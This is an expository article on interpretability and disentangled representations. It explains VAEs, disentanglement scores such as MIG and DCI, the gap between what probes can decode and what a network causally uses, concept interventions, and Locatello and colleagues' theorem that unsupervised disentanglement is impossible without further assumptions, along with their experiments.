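# Training neural networks so that their internal variables match human-named concepts

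## What it means to give a network's internal variables human names

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers call these numbers, which appear in neither the input nor the output, latent variables. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the latent variables take whatever values produce that fit. Nobody chooses what each one stands for, and many may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

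One line of research tries to train networks in which some latent variables stand for concepts, which are properties that people recognise and have names for, such as the colour of a wing or whether a door is open. A latent variable assigned to one such concept is called a named variable. It is aligned if its value follows the concept as people use the word, so that a reader can trust the label. A person could then see which properties led the network to an answer, and could overwrite the value of one variable to find out whether the answer changes.

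### Latent variables in a simple picture

In a collection of greyscale pictures, each 64 by 64 pixels and showing one bright disc on a dark background, every picture has 4,096 pixel values, but four numbers are enough to draw it: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness. Properties like these, which are assumed to generate the data, are called factors of variation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the assumption as a two-step process: the factors *z* are drawn from a distribution P(*z*), and then the picture *x* is drawn from a distribution P(*x*|*z*) that depends on them.

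An encoder is a network that turns the picture into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. The entries of the code are latent variables. With four of them, ideally each would represent one factor. Locatello and colleagues call a representation disentangled when a change in one factor changes only one entry, though they note that no formal definition of the term is widely accepted. A code can also mix factors. For example, one entry might hold size plus horizontal position, and another size minus horizontal position. Such a code loses no information, so a decoder can draw every disc from it just as well.

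Much of the work on disentanglement starts from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder does not output a fixed code. For each latent variable *j* it outputs a mean μ_j and a spread σ_j, and the code is a random draw, z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, where ε_j is standard normal noise. (Writing the draw this way keeps μ and σ outside the randomness, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change in either affects the result.) Given the code, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible picture. Training then maximises, for each picture *x*,

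$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The left-hand part is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. From it the formula subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution q(*z*|*x*) lies from a fixed distribution p(*z*), the prior. In the standard version the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1 for every latent variable, and the divergence has a simple form:

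$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and spread 1 for every picture has zero penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the picture. To transmit the size of the disc, the encoder has to give different sizes different means, with small spreads. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.8 under this formula, which is worthwhile only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

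The objective stands in for log p(*x*), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the picture. Ideally one would maximise log p(*x*) itself, but computing it means summing over every possible code, which is infeasible for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling show in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) that the objective never exceeds log p(*x*), and that the gap between the two equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the picture. Raising the objective therefore tends to improve both the model and the encoder.

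Later methods mostly change the KL term. Averaged over the data, this term equals the information that the code carries about the picture plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. The β-VAE, one of six variants that Locatello and colleagues tested, multiplies the whole term by a factor β greater than 1, which penalizes that information more heavily. The FactorVAE adds a separate penalty on statistical dependence between the latent variables. Neither change assigns names to the variables. Swapping the variables for size and brightness, and adjusting the decoder to match, leaves the value of the objective the same.

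### Why a network's variables may not be ours

Whoever drew the disc pictures knows which four properties went into them, but nobody has such a list for a network that predicts events in the world, and its latent variables may divide the world differently from the way people do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example. A building full of sensors and machinery guards a diamond, and a learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any given plan of action. A person might think of the diamond's location as one variable, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. Translating between the two is easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and then look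 up which of the person's values covers that location. But someone has to supply the translation, because without it a person looking at the predictor's variables cannot tell whether the diamond is safe, even though those variables determine the answer.

Christiano and colleagues expect real mismatches to be worse. A system might forecast society from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs, or it might use variables that a person would not recognise as abstractions. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the study, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in reading out a model's knowledge.

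The vault is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence from chess that the possibility is real. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. They then extracted concepts from its internal activity and had four of the world's top grandmasters study examples of them, and all four improved on their baseline. Four players is a small sample, but the comparison of the games does not depend on them. The result is mildly encouraging, because people could learn the concepts even though they were foreign.

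Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even where a familiar word seems to fit. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that OpenAI's researchers found to track, reasonably well, whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out. They assume that human and machine concepts differ and do not try to prove it. They also discuss the opposing view that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since larger models already write good prose and code. They reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap, which is also a prediction. But the opposing view has a further weakness, because similar outputs do not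 imply similar latent variables. Two encoders for the disc pictures can support equally good drawings even if one keeps size in its own variable and the other mixes it with position.

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. Training named variables instead uses existing words and changes the network to match them.

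### Decodable, dedicated and used

The statement that a network "represents" size can mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last. Size may be decodable, meaning that someone can compute it from the network's internal activity. The network may have a dedicated variable for size, one known place that carries it. Or the network may use that variable to produce its output. People often support a stronger claim with evidence for a weaker one.

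Even in the disc example, size can be decodable without having its own variable, and can have its own variable without the network using it. If one variable holds size plus horizontal position and another holds size minus horizontal position, half their sum gives the size exactly. But neither variable is dedicated to size, so increasing the first to enlarge the disc also moves it sideways. Even if better training gives size its own variable, an output layer that sorts discs into large and small might rely on information from another path, such as a count of bright pixels. The network uses the size variable only if changing that variable can change the classification.

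Probes are the usual tool for showing that a concept is decodable. A researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished network, records the activity *h* at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, writes the probe as ŷ = g(W*h* + b), where training adjusts W and b but not the network. A high score shows that the information is present, but a low score may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

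High probe scores can also mislead. A probe on a language model can do well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard control, a second task in which every word has a random label. If the probe does as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones means little. Networks also hold information that is irrelevant to their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in models trained on synthetic data, probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise.

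Recent experiments suggest that even a simple probe can find features a network does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, records some researchers' belief that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe risks finding features it does not. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a simple logistic probe on Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, scored 1.000 at all 32 layers, but the causal effect centred on a single early layer. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers fed the language model OLMo-2-1B sequences from a process with hidden states. A probe on the model's activity recovered the correct probabilities for those states with high accuracy, but interventions on this information failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the full internal state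 at that point.

A probe can miss places that affect a network's answer as well as flag places that do not. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the network's activity that correspond to the objects for ones from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little there. At the final layer, a probe could read the count from the corresponding parts there, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

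To show that a network uses something, a researcher has to interfere with the network's activity. One way is to delete the decoded direction and measure how far performance drops. According to *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), earlier studies of this kind found features whose removal left behaviour unchanged. Another way is a concept intervention, in which the researcher sets the variable to a chosen value and observes how the output changes.

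### Reading a finished network or shaping it in training

A probe needs a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It has the same encoder-and-decoder shape as the VAE, but its input is another network's internal activity, and its code has a very large number of entries, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The decoder rebuilds the activity as a sum of the few active entries, each multiplied by its own fixed direction:

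$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

The dictionary's entries are called features. A person names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. Features are appealing because a feature from a large dictionary may respond to only one thing, whereas a single unit in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder gives something closer to a dedicated variable than a probe does, with two reservations. First, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network's activity, so its dictionary leaves out part of the computation. Second, a feature with a convincing name may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the direction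 of a truthfulness probe with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour, and only interventions could show which ones did. They tested one truth probe in one setting, a model instructed to tell the truth or to deceive, so it is not known how much the two sets of features differ elsewhere.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are used to interpret a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to choose the variables beforehand and train the network to compute them. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by whether the interpretable parts belong to the network's own computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The simplest example of the second approach is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those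 predictions. The designer chooses which variable represents a concept such as size, and the architecture can force the output to depend on that variable.

That is an advantage over searching a finished network, but training may still put something other than size in the size variable. Many designs also leave an unnamed channel, through which information reaches the output without passing through any named variable. The more of the answer travels that way, the less of it the named variables explain. Gao and colleagues write that a network confined to human concepts may lose some of its capacity or need extra labels, which they call an "alignment tax". They also note that researchers have tried most built-in designs only at small or moderate scale, whereas anyone with access to a network's activity can train a probe on it. The two approaches are compatible, and a probe is a sensible way to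 check what a trained-in variable holds.

### The order of the work

Someone who sets out to train named variables faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve.

1. Define success. For the discs, a size variable might count as good if it rises with size and stays put when the disc moves or brightens. This comes before training because the available measures can disagree: Locatello and colleagues found systematic differences between scores that all claim to measure disentanglement.
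2. Choose the kind of supervision. Unlabelled pictures will not be enough without further assumptions. The options run from a size label on every picture, through labels on a small share of them, to weak supervision, such as the knowledge that two pictures show discs of the same size.
3. Train. In practice this usually means an objective like the VAE's, or an ordinary prediction loss, with an added term that ties chosen variables to the supervision.
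4. Check for failures. The size variable may also carry brightness, and the rest of the network may exploit it (leakage). Or training may have assigned the wrong meanings to the concept variables in a way that still gives correct final answers (a shortcut). High accuracy on the task reveals neither. A failure at this stage often sends the work back to the choice of supervision.
5. Scale up. Four factors make a short list, and one person can label a few thousand discs by hand. A language model deals with most of what people write about, so its designers would need tens of thousands of concepts, some method of choosing them, and labels in quantities that no team of people could produce.

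## How to tell whether a variable carries a concept

Suppose training on the disc pictures has finished and one latent variable should hold size. Whether it holds size depends on what a size variable is expected to do, and researchers have used "disentangled" for several different expectations.

### Three properties under one word

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) distinguishes three properties of a representation. *Disentanglement* means that each variable responds to at most one factor, so a variable that holds both size and horizontal position fails. *Completeness* means that each factor is held in a single variable. *Informativeness* is how accurately the factors can be predicted from the representation, which, as with probes, depends partly on how flexible the predictor is. People who call a representation disentangled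 because its factors are easy to read out usually mean that a linear predictor is enough.

A code can have one of these properties without the others. If two variables each hold a copy of the disc's size and nothing else, the code is disentangled in the narrow sense but not complete. If the discs come in two sizes and two brightnesses, and one variable takes a different value for each of the four combinations, the code is complete but not disentangled in that sense, because a single variable holds both size and brightness.

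Completeness is not always desirable either. Eastwood and Williams tested their measures on pictures of a teapot seen from any side. The viewing angle is circular, so a single variable that tracks it has to jump somewhere, such as from 360 degrees back to 0. In the networks they trained, several variables encoded the angle together, and some of them resembled its sine and cosine.

Do and Tran, in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, divide the term differently, into informativeness, separability and interpretability.

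### A definition from symmetries

Higgins and colleagues, in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), start from changes in the world, such as moving an object or turning it, where the other accounts start from a list of factors. They treat these changes as a group, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo any one. Suppose the group G splits into independent parts, G = G₁ × … × G_K. A representation is disentangled if the space of codes splits in the same way and each part of the group alters only its own subspace. In the linear version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) sets out formally, every change *g* acts on the code *h*(*x*) as a matrix ρ(*g*):

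$$h(g \cdot x) = \rho(g)\,h(x), \qquad \rho(g) = \rho_1(g_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \rho_K(g_K)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the matrix consists of separate blocks, one per subspace. Turning the teapot by some angle multiplies the pair (cosine, sine) by a two-by-two rotation matrix and leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

This definition settles the dispute about the teapot because it allows a subspace to have one dimension or several, depending on the group, so the pair counts as one disentangled unit. Free rotation in three dimensions needs a larger unit. Turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing it in the reverse order, so the rotations do not split into independent parts, and one subspace has to represent the object's whole orientation.

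The definition is hard to apply. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that static observations are not enough to learn a representation that meets it, and that the learner has to act and see what changes. According to *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020), no one had yet proposed a practical method for learning one. Most experiments therefore rely on scores that assume a known list of factors.

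### Two scores in full

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). It rests on two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(*v*) of a factor is the number of bits needed to specify it, which is one bit for two equally likely sizes. The mutual information I(*z*; *v*) is the number of those bits that a variable *z* supplies. For each factor one finds the variable with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all K factors:

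$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j(k)};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

Here *j*(*k*) is the most informative variable for factor *k*. If the best variable gives 0.8 bits of information about a one-bit factor and the next best gives 0.3, that factor contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/1 = 0.5. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Chen and colleagues use the gap rather than the 0.8 alone because the gap falls when variables mix factors. If one variable holds size plus position and another holds size minus position, both are about equally informative about size, so the gap is nearly zero. The gap also falls when a second variable repeats what the first holds.

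Eastwood and Williams's scores go by the initials DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute them, one trains a separate predictor for each factor, with the code as input, and records how important each variable was to each prediction. Dividing a variable's importances by their total gives weights P_ij that sum to one over the factors. The disentanglement score of variable *i* is

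$$D_i = 1 - H_K(P_i), \qquad H_K(P_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

The logarithm has base K, so the entropy is 1 when a variable matters equally for every factor. With two factors and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 and the score is about 0.53, which is low for a variable with nine-tenths of its weight on one factor. The overall score is an average weighted by each variable's total importance, so unused variables hardly affect it.

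Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's importances over the variables. If two of ten variables share the teapot's angle equally, the angle scores 1 − log₁₀ 2, or about 0.70, even though the symmetry definition allows this sharing.

### Where the scores disagree

The MIG and the DCI disentanglement score can give opposite results for the same code. If two variables are copies of size, each scores 1 on DCI disentanglement, but the MIG for size is 0. If one variable has four values for the combinations of size and brightness, and no other variable carries either factor, the MIG is 1 for both factors. But the variable will be equally important for predicting each factor if the predictor is flexible enough to read both, so its DCI disentanglement is 0. The MIG mostly measures whether only one variable carries a factor, so it is not a reliable way to check whether a named variable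 contains anything else.

Even a single score depends on how one computes it. Eastwood and Williams trained four methods, each with ten variables, on the teapot pictures, which vary in two viewing angles and three colour values. The methods were the VAE; the β-VAE; principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method; and InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that its pictures stay informative about its code. The researchers scored each code twice, once with linear predictors and once with random forests, which average many decision trees.

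| Method | Disentanglement, linear | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The codes are the same in both halves of the table, but InfoGAN's clear lead in disentanglement nearly disappears with the forests, and its prediction error rises from the lowest of the four to the third lowest. A published DCI score therefore means little unless the paper also names the predictor. *On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) turns this dependence into a separate measure of how much capacity a predictor needs to use a representation.

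Locatello and colleagues attribute the disagreements among seven scores to differences in how the scores define disentanglement and how they estimate the relation between factors and variables. Some scores, like MIG and DCI, build a table relating every variable to every factor and then reduce it to one number. Others hold a factor fixed or change it deliberately and observe the variables.

All of these scores require knowing the true factors, which is why so many results come from synthetic images. The list of factors also has to be complete. Chen and colleagues evaluated their method on dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, using size, rotation and position as factors and treating shape as noise. A size variable that also carried information about shape might therefore not have scored any lower.

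### Transferring names

Neither score depends on how the variables are labeled. If one variable follows size perfectly and another follows brightness, swapping their labels leaves both scores unchanged, even though both variables are now misnamed.

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) makes the label part of the definition, which it explains with a game. A person has a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the scene, and a display of the machine's variables. If they turn the size knob and can work out which variable responds and what its values mean, they can transfer the word "size" to that variable. In practice, the person feeds the network pictures with known properties instead of turning knobs, and looks for variables that match those properties. Even when a variable already has a name, the person should be able to confirm the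 match.

For the game to work, every variable that a person is to understand must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\left(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\right)$$

where π(*j*) picks out the one factor that goes with variable *j*, and N_j is independent noise. Marconato and colleagues call the variables aligned under two conditions. While the factor G_π(j) stays fixed, no change to the other factors may move M_j. And as the factor increases, the average of M_j must always rise or always fall. They prove that the condition about other factors is equivalent to disentanglement, in the sense that each variable responds to one factor. Alignment therefore implies disentanglement, but a disentangled variable can still fail to be aligned.

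The extra condition rules out a scrambled size variable. Suppose discs come in six sizes, and the variable's values for them, from smallest to largest, are 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3. The variable responds only to size and determines size exactly, so if no other variable carries size, the gap for size is a perfect 1. But raising the variable from 4 to 5 changes the disc from the smallest size to the second largest, and raising it again to 6 makes the disc smaller. The label "size" correctly describes the information in the variable, but it misleads anyone who expects a higher value to mean a larger disc.

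Duplicates, by contrast, do no harm under this definition because a person can trace every copy back to the same concept. Marconato and colleagues list the MIG among the ways to check the condition about other factors, but it seems a poor choice because copies reduce it to zero.

The factors that generate a picture may not be ones that a given person distinguishes. A colour-blind observer, for example, cannot tell apart some wavelengths that shaped the image, and the word "intraepithelial" is useful to a doctor but not to most patients. Marconato and colleagues therefore apply the same two conditions with the person's own concepts in place of the generating factors, so a variable can be aligned for the doctor but not for the patient.

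Marconato and colleagues also relax the definition for concepts that need several variables. They let a block of variables, such as the polar coordinates of an object's position, match a block of concepts, provided that a person can anticipate how the block will change. User studies are needed to test whether a person can do that. A block that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably fail this condition, even if the encoding lost no information.

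One suggested way to measure the rise-or-fall condition is to change one factor while holding the others fixed, then compute the rank correlation between how far the factor changed and how far the variable's average moved. For the scrambled variable, this correlation is about −0.47 over all fifteen pairs of sizes, compared with 1 for a variable that changes linearly with size. Another option is DCI with a linear predictor. A perfect score guarantees alignment, but a variable that follows size along a curve scores lower than it should. The most common check, concept accuracy, only compares the variable with people's annotations and can miss leakage.

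Some uses don't require a variable to match its concept perfectly. In a network that sorts apples into ripe and unripe, the colour variable has to be reliable for red, but perhaps not for blue.

### Testing use by setting the variable

All of these measures compare variables with factors or concepts. The layers that compute the answer appear in none of the formulas, so a size variable with perfect scores may have no influence on the output. A concept intervention tests for that influence directly. One runs the network on a picture, overwrites the size variable with a chosen value, leaves the other variables as they were, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The effect on the output *Y* is the average difference over many pictures:

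$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(M_j \leftarrow m)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(M_j \leftarrow m')\right]$$

The notation *do* means that the experimenter forces the value, whatever the picture would have produced.

Suppose a network sorts discs into large and small, and one of its variables is labelled "size". If setting that variable to the value it has for large discs turns "small" answers into "large" ones, the network uses the variable in the way its name suggests. If the answers change but follow no sensible order, the network uses the variable, but the label is wrong or the scale is scrambled. If nothing changes, the later layers may be getting size by another path or from a second copy, so researchers should set all known copies together before concluding that the network ignores the concept. They should use values that the variable takes on real pictures, because the later layers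 may respond arbitrarily to values they never received in training.

In some designs, the answer's score is a weighted sum of the named variables alone, so one can calculate the effect of changing a variable by hand. Raising it by Δ changes the score by its weight times Δ. If there are several nonlinear layers between the named variables and the answer, or an unnamed channel beside the named variables, the effect can differ from picture to picture and one has to measure it by experiment.

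In the naming game, a person changes the world and watches the variable, whereas in an intervention a person changes the variable and watches the network. Marconato and colleagues show that interventions may not behave as expected even when the variables succeed at the game. Their example is a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature. Suppose a network has one variable aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour, but no connection between the two. Heating the real metal changes both variables, because the picture changes. Raising the temperature variable by hand doesn't change the colour variable, so the later layers receive a combination that no picture would have produced: hot metal with the colour of cold metal. To find out what the network would answer about hotter metal, a person has to set both variables.

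## Why unlabelled data leave the variables undetermined

Labels are expensive, so researchers first tried to do without them. In many collections of pictures, factors such as a disc's size and position vary independently, so knowing one does not help predict the other. A training objective that favours codes with independent entries might therefore separate the factors without labels. A person would then only have to inspect each learned variable and name it.

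### Objectives meant to separate the factors

The best-known attempts change the KL term of the VAE objective. Averaged over the data, that term is a sum of three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j))$$

Here q(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and q(z_j) is the distribution of a single entry. I(*x*; *z*) is the information the code carries about the picture. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the entries are statistically independent. For two normally distributed entries with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.51. The last term measures how far each entry's distribution lies from its prior.

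The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies this whole sum by β. Since the entries are independent under the prior, a stronger pull towards the prior should make the entries of the code independent too. Burgess and colleagues also expected separation because a code with little capacity has to use it for whichever factor reduces the reconstruction error most. Their AnnealedVAE raises the capacity gradually, in the hope that the encoder will learn one factor at a time.

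Kim and Mnih considered the β-VAE's heavier penalty on information neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement. Their FactorVAE keeps the KL term at its usual weight and penalises the total correlation separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}} - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

The β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the MIG, adds the same penalty. Calculating the penalty exactly would involve the whole training set at every step, so both methods estimate it. FactorVAE trains a classifier to distinguish real codes from codes made by shuffling entries between pictures, while the β-TCVAE computes a biased estimate from samples.

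None of these penalties necessarily separates size from position. Suppose size and position are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and one variable holds their sum while another holds their difference. The covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of size minus the variance of position, which is zero. Because the sum and difference are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The total correlation of this mixed code is therefore zero, the same as for a code that stores size and position separately.

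### The impossibility theorem

A model's latent variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes. The usual harmless changes are reordering the variables and replacing any one of them with an invertible function of itself, such as its logarithm; mixing two variables is not harmless.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence alone does not give identifiability. Let *z* be a list of *d* > 1 factors with any distribution that has a density of the form p(*z*) = ∏ p(z_i), which means that the factors are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, each mapping the set of possible values of *z* onto itself, such that

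$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i, j, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable depends on every old factor, so the new code is completely entangled with the old one. The other condition means that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*.

Suppose a generator *g* produces each picture from its factors, *x* = *g*(*z*). A second model can use the variables ẑ = *f*(*z*) and a generator that first undoes *f* and then applies *g*. It produces the same pictures with the same probabilities, and its latent variables have the same distribution as *z*. But a code that is disentangled with respect to *z* is entangled with respect to ẑ, and vice versa. A learning method that uses only pictures cannot distinguish the two models, so the code it learns cannot be disentangled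 in both cases. More pictures do not help, because the distribution of pictures is identical under both models.

### Two normal factors turned by 45 degrees

The simplest case has two independent factors, say size and brightness, each on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution. Turning the plane of factor values by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

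A disc of average brightness whose size is one unit above average is the point (1, 0), which moves to (0.71, 0.71). A disc of average size whose brightness is one unit above average is the point (0, 1), which moves to (−0.71, 0.71). Each new variable therefore changes whenever either factor changes.

The distribution stays the same because the joint density of the original factors,

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

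depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation does not alter distances. The new variables are again independent standard normals. A decoder that turns the code back by 45 degrees before drawing will produce every picture as before. It does not even have to be a larger network, since its first layer of weights can absorb the rotation. A preference for simple networks would therefore not settle which code is right.

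### The proof for other distributions

Most distributions change when rotated. For example, if both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their joint distribution fills a square, and a square rotated by 45 degrees no longer matches the original. The proof avoids this problem by converting the factors to normal variables, rotating those, and converting back.

1. Replace each factor by the share of cases at or below its value, g_i(u) = P(z_i ≤ u_i). The result is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the factor's own distribution.
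2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution function to each result. The variables are now independent standard normals. Call this step *h*.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix *A* (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The outcome is still a set of independent standard normals.
4. Undo *h* and then *g*, which restores each factor's original distribution.

Written as one formula, the function is

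$$f(u) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\, h(g(u)))\big)$$

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each variable separately, so only *A* mixes them. By the chain rule, the derivative of f_i with respect to u_j is the nonzero matrix entry A_ij multiplied by factors that are almost never zero. Locatello and colleagues construct such matrices using a free parameter between 0 and 0.5, and each value gives a different *f*.

Suppose size and brightness are two uniform factors. A disc that is larger than 84 per cent of the others and of median brightness is then at the point (0.84, 0.50), and its normal scores are about (1, 0). Rotating the scores by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives about (0.76, 0.76). The disc now has the same value on both variables, and across all discs the variables are still uniform and independent.

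The core of this result dates from 1999, when Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them, has no unique solution. Locatello and colleagues credit that work and describe their new contribution as explicitly constructing two codes that are completely entangled with each other.

Linear mixtures are easier to separate. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, explain that a linear mixture of sufficiently non-normal sources is closer to normal than the sources are, so a program can find the sources by searching for the least normal directions. In the nonlinear case this difference disappears, because *f* leaves the distribution of every variable unchanged.

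### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how existing methods behave in practice, which the theorem leaves open. They trained six methods: the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the covariances between variables towards zero. They used six penalty strengths for each method, 50 random seeds for each strength, and seven data sets, giving 12,600 combinations. A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The data sets contained synthetic or staged pictures of cars, toys, simple shapes and other subjects, with known factors. In one set, the shapes appeared on patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

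The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over scores and data sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky seed was enough for a run with a poor setting to beat one with a good setting. Locatello and colleagues had fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so a particular method might have done better with other strengths.

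As their designers intended, stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise. But users normally take the noise-free means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose with the strength of the penalty. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies directly to the means.

Large differences between runs would be tolerable if researchers could identify the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with four quantities that need no labels (the reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE objective and the total correlation) and found no consistent relation. They also tried choosing settings on a data set with known factors and using them on another, although even with a good setting, results would still vary with the seed. With the same score and data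 set but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the score was also different.

An impressive example of unsupervised disentanglement in a paper shows that the researchers trained at least one good model. But if they used labels to find that model, the method as a whole was not unsupervised.

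The same experiment tested whether disentangled codes reduce the number of examples needed for later learning, a common reason for wanting them. For each model, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from the code, then divided the average accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled and codes trained with labels might behave differently. Accuracy itself rose with most of the scores on the dSprites variants, but some scores may partly measure how much information a code contains. Their longer 2020 study, with over 14,000 models and eight data sets, reached the same conclusions.

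### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns arbitrary generators. It does not imply that every method fails on every data set, because a method may have an inductive bias, a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues make this point and add that the data must also have the structure that the bias favours. Otherwise, the method will consistently learn the wrong variables, so stable results across random seeds do not prove that the variables are correct.

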